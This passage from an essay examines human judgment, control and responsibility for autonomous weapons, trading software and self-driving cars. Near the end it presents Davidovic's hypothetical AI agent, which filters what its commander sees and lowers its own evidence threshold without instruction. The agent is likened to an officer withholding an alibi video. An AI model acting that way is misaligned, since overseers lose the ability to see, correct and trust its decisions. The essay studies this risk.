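This causes trouble for tracing, because the person who answers for a decision may be unable to explain it. Kozlovski gives the example of a meal-planning program that recommends a banana over a pear. The program's explanation is that the banana is creamy. The explanation doesn't rank creaminess above the pear's sweetness, and it acknowledges that there were good reasons to choose the pear, so the user still doesn't know why the program chose the banana. This kind of explanation would be a much more serious problem if software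 recommended giving an organ to one patient rather than another. A doctor could tell the second patient's family what counted in favour of the first patient, but not why it outweighed the reasons for choosing the second.

Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research but mentions several candidates. Software could decline to make a recommendation when the reasons don't settle the choice, but it would be of little use if it did so often. Its designers could pick one precise definition of a vague standard, such as fairness in allocation, and apply it every time. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks a person facing such a choice can commit to one option and thereby create a new reason for it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) adapts Chang's idea to groups. It recommends that developers identify these choices early and resolve them with the people affected.

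Which of these is possible depends partly on how much time there is to decide. If organ allocation software ranks two patients equally, a doctor or a committee may have time to choose between them. When a ship's gun has to respond to an aircraft that might be friendly, there is no time for a person to choose between protecting the crew and sparing the aircraft. Somebody has to make that choice before the gun is switched on, and be ready to explain it afterwards.

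## Moral judgment in design, authorisation and limits of use

In an article for the Modern War Institute, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines an armed drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone requests its operator's permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating with one second left, so the drone fires without an answer and kills six noncombatants. The public then debates whether the operator had meaningful control. Trabucco asks instead about the developers and the campaign planner who approved autonomous strikes in remote areas. One of them must have decided that the drone could fire if the operator didn't answer, and had far more than 15 seconds to consider that decision.

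Roff and Moyes divide human control of weapons into three layers: before a war, during attacks and afterwards. Just Security's later *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats the decisions of a weapon's developers, then its commanders and then its operators as forms of control. These life-cycle accounts offer an alternative to putting a person inside a fast loop, because people make the moral decisions earlier, when they have time, and check the results later.

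### From purpose to purchase

The earliest moral question is whether a machine should do the job at all. Political and military leaders usually answer it when they decide what to have built. A navy that orders a gun to stop missiles has made a different moral choice from one that orders a drone to hunt people. Scientists can also answer it by refusing to take part. Roff and Moyes recall the biologists who halted research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s because they feared its possible dangers. But Roff and Moyes think it may be unreasonable to expect weapons engineers to design for human control if nobody outside the laboratory demands it.

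Developers then choose the examples a system learns from and decide which mistakes it should try hardest to avoid. Suppose a ship's gun estimates the probability *p* that an approaching object is a missile. Let *M* be the harm if the gun holds fire and a missile hits the ship, and *F* the harm if the gun shoots down something else. If the gun always hits what it fires at, holding fire has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and firing has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Firing therefore does less expected harm when:

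p > F ÷ (F + M)

If a missile would kill 40 sailors, and the object might instead be a helicopter carrying ten people, counting every life equally means firing once the probability of a missile exceeds 0.2. The gun would fire even if the object was almost four times as likely to be the helicopter as a missile. If the object might be an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold rises to 0.88. Many people would reject the 0.2 threshold because they don't think a navy may shoot down innocent people whenever doing so is expected to save more lives. The formula can't resolve that disagreement, so a programmer who enters 0.2 is making a moral decision on which the lives of everyone in the helicopter may depend.

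Other choices by developers are harder to see. If the training data don't represent the places where an army will use a weapon, the weapon may repeatedly misidentify the same kind of object. Just Security warns that unless lawyers take part from the beginning, developers end up deciding questions about the law of war as if they were technical details. Developers also choose the wording on the screen, and Trabucco points out that an operator may react differently to a 95 percent probability that a target is an enemy than to a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't.

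Testers and the officials who accept their results decide how reliable the system has to be. In Technology and Society, Cummings proposes replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human certification". A senior decision-maker would certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. The manufacturer and the military would have to prove that the weapon can identify the target better than a person could in similar circumstances. Cummings thought in 2019 that the Tomahawk cruise missile already met this standard for well-mapped buildings and bridges. Weapons relying on machine learning did not, because image-recognition software could identify a school bus in its usual position but not in unusual ones, and vehicles on a battlefield are often on their sides.

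Advance certification moves human error to an earlier stage but doesn't remove it. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a Yugoslav warehouse about 500 yards away. The satellite-guided bomb flew to the coordinates people had chosen, and reviewers had missed the mistake.

A buyer has to decide whether the test results justify owning the system, and who will pay if it fails. The United States protects weapons manufacturers from liability for accidents on the battlefield. Cummings wants to end that protection, especially for autonomous weapons, so that manufacturers share the burden of proving that their products are safe.

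Suppliers can also set conditions, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) says the refusal may be valuable but objects that it makes a human's approval look like the main safeguard. A supplier that cares about moral judgment would also have to ask what its customer's approvers can see and how long they have to decide.

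### The last decision a person can make

Someone then has to authorise a particular use. Roorda (2015), in *NATO’s Targeting Process*, argues that every attack has a central decision, after which no human can influence the direct violence. A sniper makes this decision by pulling the trigger. With a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it comes after launch, when reprogramming is no longer feasible. With a weapon that patrols an area looking for tanks, it comes at launch, perhaps long before any tank appears.

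The person who makes this decision must judge whether the likely effects will be lawful and consistent with their orders. According to Roorda, that depends on how well they know five things:

- the situation at the time
- how the weapon will behave
- how the situation might change before the weapon takes effect
- how accurate the intelligence is
- what the law and their orders require

If they aren't convinced, they should keep planning or cancel the attack.

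NATO's procedure requires a lot of human judgment before that point. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets, such as electric power or military supplies. Staff work out what effects the commander wants, investigate possible targets, compare weapons and assign one, plan the mission in detail and later assess the results. If several targets would give a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Roorda therefore thinks it is misleading to say that an autonomous weapon "selects" its targets, since people have already narrowed the choice several times.

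NATO's procedure raises a difficulty for this argument. It separates targets that staff have investigated individually, such as one vehicle at a known location, from those they know only by type, such as any enemy vehicle of a certain model. When a vehicle of that type turns up, staff must collect more information about it, and an officer with the right authority must approve the attack. A weapon that searches for tanks and attacks them by itself does so without that officer's approval. An army could compensate by limiting where the weapon searches, but it would be replacing a step in NATO's procedure rather than following it.

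### Operating limits for a ship's gun

Operating limits restrict in advance what a system may act on, where, for how long and how often. The commander of a ship with an automatic gun might set limits like these, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

| Limit | Setting |
|---|---|
| Target type | Objects that fly faster than 200 metres per second, below 300 metres, on course to hit the ship, and send no friendly signal |
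| Area | Within three kilometres of the ship, except for the sector where friendly aircraft land, and never in port |
| Duration | 30 minutes, after which automatic mode switches off unless the commander renews it |
| Number of engagements | Four, after which the gun stops until the commander restarts it |

The limit on target type protects helicopters, which fly much more slowly than missiles. The limit on duration makes the commander check for friendly and civilian aircraft at least every half hour. The limit on engagements protects against unforeseen mistakes. Even if a fault makes the gun treat everything as a missile, the gun can attack only four objects before a person has to look.

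The same limit leaves the ship exposed to a fifth missile. A commander who expects a large attack might raise the number to 20 and accept that a fault could then do five times as much damage. This is a moral judgment about whose lives to risk. It resembles the one a sailor at the gun would otherwise have to make in two seconds, but the commander can take an afternoon over it and get advice.

Limits can also make up for a weapon's weaknesses. Wood (2026) describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibration to tell tanks from cars but may confuse tanks with bulldozers. Its users could keep it away from farms and construction sites, or use it only at night, when enemy tanks are in the field and farmers aren't. Some limits are physical. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, whatever goes wrong with its software.

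Roorda notices a paradox. The more sophisticated a weapon is, the less its commander may understand how it will react, and so the more tightly they may want to restrict it. A weapon designed for complex places may then be used mostly in simple ones.

The gun at sea is an easy case. Sari (2026) observes that armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning are likely to extend their use to more kinds of target and place. A missile is fairly simple to describe by its speed and course, but no such description identifies an enemy fighter in ordinary clothes on a busy street. Commanders could still limit the area, time and number of shots there, which would reduce the number of people the weapon could wrongly kill but would not help it distinguish fighters from civilians.

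### Monitoring, review and withdrawal

Just Security describes three jobs for the operators of a running system: guiding it by approving updates, observing it, and stopping it if it may break the law or leave its mission. Operators may have the least control of anyone in the chain, because they come last and can easily tire or lose concentration. They must make the moral judgment of when a surprise is serious enough to justify stopping the system. Commanders can make part of that judgment in advance, for instance by ordering the crew to switch off automatic mode whenever they lose radio contact with friendly aircraft.

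After a weapon is used, reviewers decide what counts as a failure. For example, if a navy records only the missiles its gun missed, it will never learn how often the gun nearly fired at a helicopter. In NATO's procedure, the results of the review inform the commander's next goals. Roff and Moyes say that review also affects behaviour beforehand, because people take more care if they know they will face consequences.

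A senior officer or official must also be able to withdraw the system, and must decide how much doubt is enough to stop using a weapon that may still be saving lives. Just Security expects commanders to arrange new legal reviews if a system has changed substantially. A navy could go further and decide, before it buys a gun, that if one ever fires at a friendly aircraft, it will take every gun of that type out of automatic mode until investigators find the cause. Officials can make that commitment more easily before the whole fleet depends on the gun.

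### Knight Capital

Electronic trading shows what happens when people set a limit but don't connect it to the machine. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the causes in a 2013 order against the firm.

Knight was installing new software on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the market. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a trading program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a setting that had once switched that program on. When the market opened, the old program began sending orders, and because of an earlier change to the code, it could not detect when it had bought or sold enough. While handling 212 small customer orders, it made over four million trades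 in 154 stocks.

Knight's system made about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them one at a time. A person on the loop did not save the firm either. Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. While looking for the fault, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old program on those servers too.

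An enforced limit on Knight Capital's total position would have worked. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but it had not linked that account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure. By the time the trading stopped, Knight held positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

An American rule, the SEC's market access rule, already required such a control. The SEC adopted it in 2010, partly because it worried about firms that let orders reach an exchange unchecked. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders before they go out if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if their price, size or duplication suggests a mistake. The broker must keep these controls under its own direct authority and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify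 every year that they comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first the agency had brought under the rule.

The rule leaves each trade to software but requires people to decide how much a firm may risk. That decision is partly moral because a firm that trades wildly can distort prices for other investors and, if it collapses, leave them with losses. Executives have weeks to choose a limit, which a computer can then enforce in less than a thousandth of a second. Knight's case also shows why a life-cycle account has to include the engineering, since the firm's judgment about its risks was sensible on paper.

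### What the person is for

Where people should exercise judgment depends on why anyone wants them there. Davidovic distinguishes five purposes of human control, and each puts the person in a different place:

| Purpose | Where the person belongs |
|---|---|
| Safety and precision | Wherever evidence shows that they reduce mistakes |
| Responsibility | Anywhere in the chain, if their responsibility is clear and they understand enough to make a justified decision |
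| Dignity | At the final step, so that a human is the immediate cause of a death |
| Democratic engagement and consent | Among the people the system affects, who need to understand its decisions and be able to challenge them |
| Institutional stability | Where the public can see them and will trust the institution more |

The ship's gun and Knight's software show how these purposes can conflict. If the navy wants safety, it should keep the sailor away from the trigger and put the commander in charge of the limits. If it wants a human to be the immediate cause of every death, the sailor has to fire, even if that means more deaths. Knight's customers needed neither arrangement, but a patient whose insurer refuses a claim may mainly want to challenge the decision.

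Institutional stability is the least comfortable of these purposes, because the appearance of control may be enough to achieve it. Davidovic gives the example of a backup driver who reassures pedestrians but makes a self-driving car no safer. It would be humanwashing to present that driver as a safeguard.

Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that policies on military AI cannot work until they specify which form of human control they mean. PRIO (2025), the Oslo research institute where she works, summarises her classification as covering the purpose of human involvement, its type, and its target, meaning what the policy is supposed to govern. The types include direct control, judgment, deliberation, and making sure that a system preserves someone's intentions or values. A navy that promised "appropriate human judgment" over its gun would have to say something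 like "the commander controls the conditions under which automatic mode may run, to prevent mistakes", which an outsider could check.

### Whether each attack needs a new decision

Critics of autonomous weapons object that a judgment made in advance isn't about the particular person who dies. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, bases the objection on the human rights to life and due process. States may override the right to life only under strict conditions, and Asaro thinks the law already assumes a human will consider whether those conditions hold. From this he derives a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has found that use of force legitimate "in each and every case".

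O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Killing*, adds that a human must make any decision to kill at or very near the time of the lethal impact. Even when the law permits a soldier to fire, the soldier must still consult their conscience, and whether force is necessary depends on the circumstances at that moment. Someone who programmed a computer months or years earlier knew nothing of those circumstances. O'Connell would keep this rule even if scientists could copy the human conscience, because nobody can hold a machine accountable. The treaty she proposes covers offensive force, so it would be less restrictive of a gun that shoots down incoming missiles than of a drone that searches for people.

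Roorda replies that the law of war judges the effects of an attack and doesn't require the weapon itself to tell soldiers from civilians. A weapon that can't do so may still be lawful in a place without civilians. Wood objects that a rule requiring human judgment at the time would condemn weapons that armies have used for decades without controversy. Artillery crews can't call back a shell, and a soldier who throws a grenade into a building doesn't know exactly who is inside. Both control their weapons because they choose when and where to use them and know the risks.

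Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks humans need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop. He even considers some autonomous weapons better in this respect than software that recommends targets for a human to approve. A commander who is about to launch an autonomous weapon knows that they will soon be unable to control it and has to think the attack through, so Wood sees the weapon as extending the commander's will. An officer who receives a recommendation can simply defer to it, which Wood describes as offloading their will to the machine.

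Wood's examples support him up to a point. A shell lands within a minute or so, and little is likely to change before it does. A landmine may wait for years, and most countries have banned anti-personnel mines largely because the soldier who lays one cannot know who will step on it. Wood recognises that users need more precautions as the delay grows, but he denies that distance in time can by itself undermine control. After a long enough delay, though, the user no longer knows whether the facts that made the original judgment reasonable still hold.

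Roff and Moyes take a position between the two sides. They want human control at every stage, but deny that a general's earlier orders can replace a judgment about each attack. In their view, a weapon must not move from one attack to the next without a new human order. They also admit that nobody has settled how far apart in space or time the targets of one attack can be.

The disagreement is therefore largely about how much one decision can cover. A commander who switches on the ship's gun for half an hour, over a few kilometres of sea they have just checked, has made something close to a judgment about one attack. That isn't true if the commander sends drones to search a province for a week, because by the last day they would know very little about the people the drones might find. O'Connell doesn't say how many minutes count as "near", but limits on area and duration could make her requirement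 something a commander can follow.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues from experience for judgment on the spot. In August 2009, he was leading a platoon in the mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

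Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and he thinks soldiers can interpret the scene in a way software cannot. His own story is weak evidence for that, since he was present, experienced and well informed, and still got it wrong. He says software might have noticed contradictions in his information. The story is better evidence that a person who is present will feel answerable. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where operating limits are easiest to write.

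### Judgments that nobody can write down

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a deeper problem with settling moral questions in advance. Many philosophers believe that no set of rules can capture moral judgment. People who apply a moral rule also need to recognise when it doesn't fit, and any rule about exceptions would have exceptions of its own. If so, programmers cannot write down everything a weapon needs to make moral decisions.

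Operating limits offer a partial answer, because they don't require anyone to write down the whole of morality. Armies already rely on written rules of engagement for similar reasons. The commander of the ship only needs a rule that works for half an hour over a small area of sea, and can turn the gun off in places where the rule might fail, but must recognise which places those are. If a refugee's light aircraft flies low and fast towards the ship, the limits won't help unless somebody anticipated such a case.

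Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have another argument that would apply even to a machine that always made the right choice. They compare the machine to a racist soldier who joins a just war for the chance to kill people of an ethnic group he hates. Even if he only ever killed legitimate targets, people would still find something wrong with sending him, because he kills for the wrong reasons. Like the soldier, the machine doesn't kill for the right reasons, even though it has no wrong ones.

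Wood would answer that a machine, like a thermostat, makes no decisions and has no reasons, so the only reasons to judge are those of the people who use it. That answer is convincing for the ship's gun, which follows a rule its commander can read, but it would be much less so for a machine that had to interpret its instructions.

### Dignity

Even a perfectly accurate weapon might wrong the people it kills. According to the argument from dignity, when a machine kills someone because they matched a pattern in its sensor data, no one has considered whether that particular person should die. Heyns (2017), a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, accepts that humans who activate an autonomous weapon remain in the "wider" loop. The argument still applies, because those humans have never considered the individual victim.

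Most people who kill from a distance, such as a pilot who bombs a barracks or a gunner who shells a trench, do not know who they are killing. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, reviews the different meanings of "dignity" and concludes that autonomous weapons may violate it in several ways, but so do other weapons. She advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

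The dignity argument is strongest where an army attacks a particular person rather than a barracks, because the attack then depends on a claim about who that person is. But having a human approve the attack does not by itself respect that person's dignity. If an officer spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is a man, nobody has considered whether he should die. Taking dignity seriously would require careful attention to each person, which would rule out some quick human approvals as well as autonomous attacks. This requirement does not apply to a gun that shoots at missiles, because it is not aimed at people.

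### Models trained to weigh values

The ship's commander can read the rule that the gun follows, but the developer of a large language model doesn't write such a rule for every situation. The model learns from a vast amount of text, then from examples and principles the developer chooses, and it can answer moral questions that the developer never considered.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document, which it calls a constitution, on how it wants its Claude models to behave. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping anyone create biological weapons capable of mass casualties. On most other matters, Anthropic prefers to give reasons and cultivate judgment rather than set rules. It acknowledges that rules are more predictable and easier to check, but thinks they often don't cover the situation that arises and can lead to bad results if a model follows them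 rigidly. The constitution is guidance for Anthropic's general-purpose models, not for weapons systems.

When such a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, its developer's judgment explains the refusal, because people decided the matter and wrote it down. When the model favours one person's privacy over another's safety, the developer's judgment explains the answer less clearly, because the developer chose the model's values but may never have thought about that conflict. Testing helps, since a developer who has examined and approved hundreds of similar answers has exercised some judgment about the next one. In a situation unlike any of the tests, the developer can do little more than hope that the training will carry over.

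A defender might compare the model to a junior officer. People still consider a general to be in command when the general explains the army's aim, trains the officer and trusts them with the details. But the officer uses their own judgment and can be held accountable for it. If the model is like the officer, part of the judgment no longer belongs to the people who trained it, and nobody can hold the model accountable for that part.

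Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that this problem rules out some military uses of AI agents built on language models. Suppose a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks may be carrying a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent decides what evidence would help, sends drones to look for it, chooses which sensors to trust and judges when it knows enough. If it remembers that the shade of a tree once made a vehicle look a different colour, it might accept a lower level of confidence next time without being told to.

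As a low minimum, Davidovic requires human judgment in such a system to be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened. She thinks the agent fails this test even if a human approves the final strike. In her summary of the paper, she compares the agent to a police officer who shows a prosecutor the evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that supports his alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith, but the officer has determined the outcome.

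She also considers the reply that people exercised their judgment when they designed and tested the agent. She agrees that humans needn't decide at every step, but argues that their judgment can become too remote from the outcome to explain it, as it does when an agent breaks a commander's goal into its own smaller goals and revises them as its memory grows. This is consistent with her earlier view that a commander can judge a description of targets instead of each target, because that view assumed a fixed description, and the agent keeps reinterpreting its instructions. Wood's defence of autonomous weapons excludes these agents too, because he assumes that a weapon does not keep learning while in use.

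Davidovic concedes that nobody has settled how remote is too remote. Her argument is strongest for an agent that decides what its commander sees. It is weaker for one that only converts reports into a standard format, because the commander can compare the result with the original. Her argument also doesn't imply that the commander should have a more prominent button. Among other reforms, Davidovic recommends controls that no language model interprets and new methods of testing.

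That last recommendation matters for operating limits. If a commander tells an agent in plain language to attack no more than four targets without asking, the agent has to interpret what counts as a target and what counts as asking. It would not have to interpret either if the launcher locked after four shots.

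## Who answers for what the system does

Suppose the ship's gun shoots down a friendly helicopter, although its commander chose sensible limits and the gun kept to them. Someone who asks who is responsible may be asking any of four questions:

- *Who caused it?* The gun did, but so did the commander who switched it on, the engineer who programmed it, the officials who bought it and the pilot who flew towards the ship. Causing a harm doesn't require doing anything wrong.
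- *Who is to blame?* A person deserves blame if they intended the harm or carelessly risked it, and have no good excuse.
- *Who is legally liable?* The law may require the navy to compensate the crew's families even if nobody deserves blame.
- *Who owes an explanation?* The families may want to know why the gun fired and what the navy will change. The admiral who has to tell them may have taken command after the accident.

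Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), which started the philosophical debate, combined several of these kinds of responsibility. For Matthias, a person is responsible for an action if they should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs, or if others may rightly resent or praise them for it. He usually treated moral and legal responsibility as one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) later distinguished gaps in blame, in moral explanation, in public accountability and in people's active sense of their duty to prevent harm. The distinction matters in practice because a payment to the families does not explain why the gun fired.

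### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manual specifies how a machine will behave, which lets the operator predict and control it. The operator answers for what the machine does if it follows the specification, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.

A machine that keeps learning after its sale has no fixed specification. Matthias gives the example of lifts that learn by trial and error how people move around an office tower. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, they learn to wait there, and afterwards they have to learn a new pattern. They will make mistakes, and one of these mistakes may strand an executive for half an hour and cost a company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not predict that particular mistake, and no operator directs the lifts.

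Matthias doesn't think supervision would help. No person could direct sixteen lifts in real time, and a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas is useful because no specialist is there to check it.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the problem to war in a 2007 paper that is also called *Killer Robots*. Together, the two papers make this argument:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to foresee it.
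2. Some machines learn or choose for themselves, so that no person has enough control over some of the harms they cause.
3. It makes no sense to blame the machine.
4. For some harms, it is therefore unfair to blame anyone.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if it is typically unfair to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
6. It is therefore wrong to fight with weapons of this kind.

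Matthias stops at the fourth step. He thinks society cannot do without learning machines, so morality and law have to find a way to deal with the gap. Sparrow adds the last two steps. He thinks people owe it even to their enemies to have someone answer for killing them, and that an army that ignores this treats its enemies "like vermin".

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would take too many resources. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the aircraft could choose badly, and blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commander took a risk by sending the aircraft, as an officer does when firing artillery. But if the aircraft chose its own target, the commander would be taking the blame for the aircraft's decision.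 Punishing the aircraft would mean making it suffer in a way that people could pity, and Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever suffer like that. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make too many of their own choices for their commanders to control them, but understand too little to deserve the blame.

He thinks a human who approves each attack would close the gap, but only for a while, because he expects armies to drop the approval as battles speed up. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer that labels one dot on the screen as an enemy and another as a friend, so it is still unclear who answers for the label.

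Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to every automatic weapon. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were like artillery shells that may go astray, and that whoever fires them is responsible. The same goes for the ship's gun, which follows a rule its commander can read. An AI agent that keeps reinterpreting its commander's instructions is much closer to the kind of weapon Sparrow had in mind.

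### Replies to the argument

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, denies premise 2, that nobody has enough control. He argues that a commander controls *whether* the weapon inflicts harm, since the harm follows if they give the order and doesn't if they withhold it. This seems right for harm in general, but less clearly right for the bombing of soldiers who were surrendering, because the commander ordered an attack but didn't specifically order an attack on those soldiers.

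A related reply is that the commander could at least foresee the risk. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to find out what could go wrong. When the vehicle injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, because she could have foreseen accidents of that kind, even though she couldn't have foreseen that particular one. On this reply, premise 2 is false whenever someone was malicious, reckless or negligent.

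Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say which behaviour a machine's autonomy is supposed to excuse. It can't excuse carelessness, and people who took proper care wouldn't deserve blame for an accident with an ordinary machine either. He does not conclude, however, that there are no gaps.

One possible answer is that nobody yet knows what proper care is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. People would call that negligent today, but hardly anyone had experience with worms then, so it was harder to say what a careful programmer would have done. Learning machines may create similar gaps while they are new, which gives regulators a reason to write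 standards of care early.

Other philosophers hold that a group can be responsible even if none of its members is. They accept the first three premises but deny that the fourth step follows, because the argument considers only individuals and machines. A paper summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that the people who develop an AI system are all involved with a machine but have no moral connection to one another, so nobody can treat them as a single person. This is a fair objection to blaming everyone who ever contributed code to a system, but it is much weaker against blaming a navy or a company, which has leaders, makes decisions under its own rules and can change its behaviour after criticism.

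Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that moral responsibility is flexible enough to include new technologies, which challenges premise 3. People can correct a machine, restrict it or take it out of service, but the helicopter crew's families would hardly feel that retraining the gun meant someone had answered for the deaths.

Königs also denies premise 5, and asks why a gap would matter if there were one. A common worry is that people will be careless if nobody can blame them. He replies that careless people remain blameworthy, so people still have an incentive to take care. He adds that a government could show respect for the dead with a monument or a minute's silence, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons. These replies are persuasive about accidents that happen despite everyone's care. Matthias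 himself accepts that society bears the loss from some accidents. His example is a vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm while being controlled by radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive.

Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* and argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Handing a choice in which every option wrongs someone to a machine might spare a person guilt. The same relief would be dangerous for choices that people ought to find hard, such as whether to bomb a building with civilians inside.

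Königs's reply about incentives has a practical weakness, because people have reason to worry about being blamed for carelessness only if someone can find out about it. A company that hides its test results can escape the blame it deserves, particularly if an employee was at the controls.

### The driver in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. No self-driving car was previously known to have killed a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the last seconds from the report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigated the crash:

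| Time before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Is driving itself, as it has for 19 minutes | Looks down, allegedly at her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg | |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | Classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other" | |
| 1.5 seconds | Predicts a collision for the first time | |
| 0.2 seconds | Finds the collision unavoidable, starts to slow down and gives its first warning | |
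| 0.02 seconds | | Takes the wheel |

Uber had not programmed the car to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, Uber had also made the car wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. Vasquez was supposed to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake for the whole trip, because touching either would have switched off the self-driving mode.

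In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like Vasquez's a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had little control over what happened absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

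Vasquez's case is less clear-cut than her critics or her defenders suggest. A warning of 0.2 seconds was useless, but her job was to watch the road. Tempe police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. If she was watching her phone, she deserves some blame. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but it also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent when the car nearly always drove well. Uber chose the software, the delay and a job that few people could do attentively for long, but Vasquez was the only person a court punished.

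Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, so Chiodo and colleagues go too far when they write that the law failed to hold Uber accountable in any way. The four questions had different answers in Tempe. The car's software, Uber's managers and Vasquez all helped cause the death. Vasquez took the criminal blame, Uber paid, and a public agency explained what happened.

### Liable, but not in control

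Wagner argues in *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019) that companies and governments create positions like Vasquez's all the time. He calls the result "quasi-automation", in which a system is effectively fully automated but includes a human to rubber-stamp what it does. One of his examples is drivers of partly self-driving cars, who, according to studies he cites, need about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. In an emergency, these drivers are mainly there to reassure the public and to be liable.

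Wagner's example of police at borders shows how this can happen without anyone planning it. Software combines passengers' booking records with data from social media and estimates how likely each person is to be a criminal. An officer then decides whom to search. The officer may ignore the software, but Wagner thinks this is very unlikely in practice, partly because the police use each search to test whether the software's predictions are right. The officer is personally liable for a wrongful search, but Wagner found no framework under which the developers would be liable for a bad prediction. His evidence about what officers do is thin, since it rests partly on conversations with people who know the field.

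Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. Most of them, such as too little time, training, information or authority, overlap with the conditions for nominal presence. A more original sign is how much legal liability the person bears. The more they stand to lose if the system fails, the more likely it is that their employer put them there to take the liability. Heavy liability isn't conclusive, because surgeons bear it and are very much in control. It is most telling when the person faces severe penalties but has little time to make each decision.

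Wagner blames the problem on what he calls binary liability, the assumption that either a human or a machine must be at fault. Lawmakers write special safeguards for fully automated decisions, and a company can avoid them by adding a person who simply clicks to approve what the system decides. Wagner would extend the safeguards to this kind of quasi-automation. Companies would then gain nothing from adding a token reviewer, and might give reviewers enough time and training to do the job.

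The person in the loop may also want to shift responsibility to the system. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) says the most pressing ethical risk of military AI is that commanders will use these systems as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgment. A commander can then say that the machine recommended the strike, while the manufacturer says that the commander approved it.

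### Policies that protect the people who chose the system

According to Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), governments have built the same arrangement into their rules. Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on how officials should oversee algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine. Others emphasise the official's discretion or require oversight to be "meaningful", a word that none of them defines.

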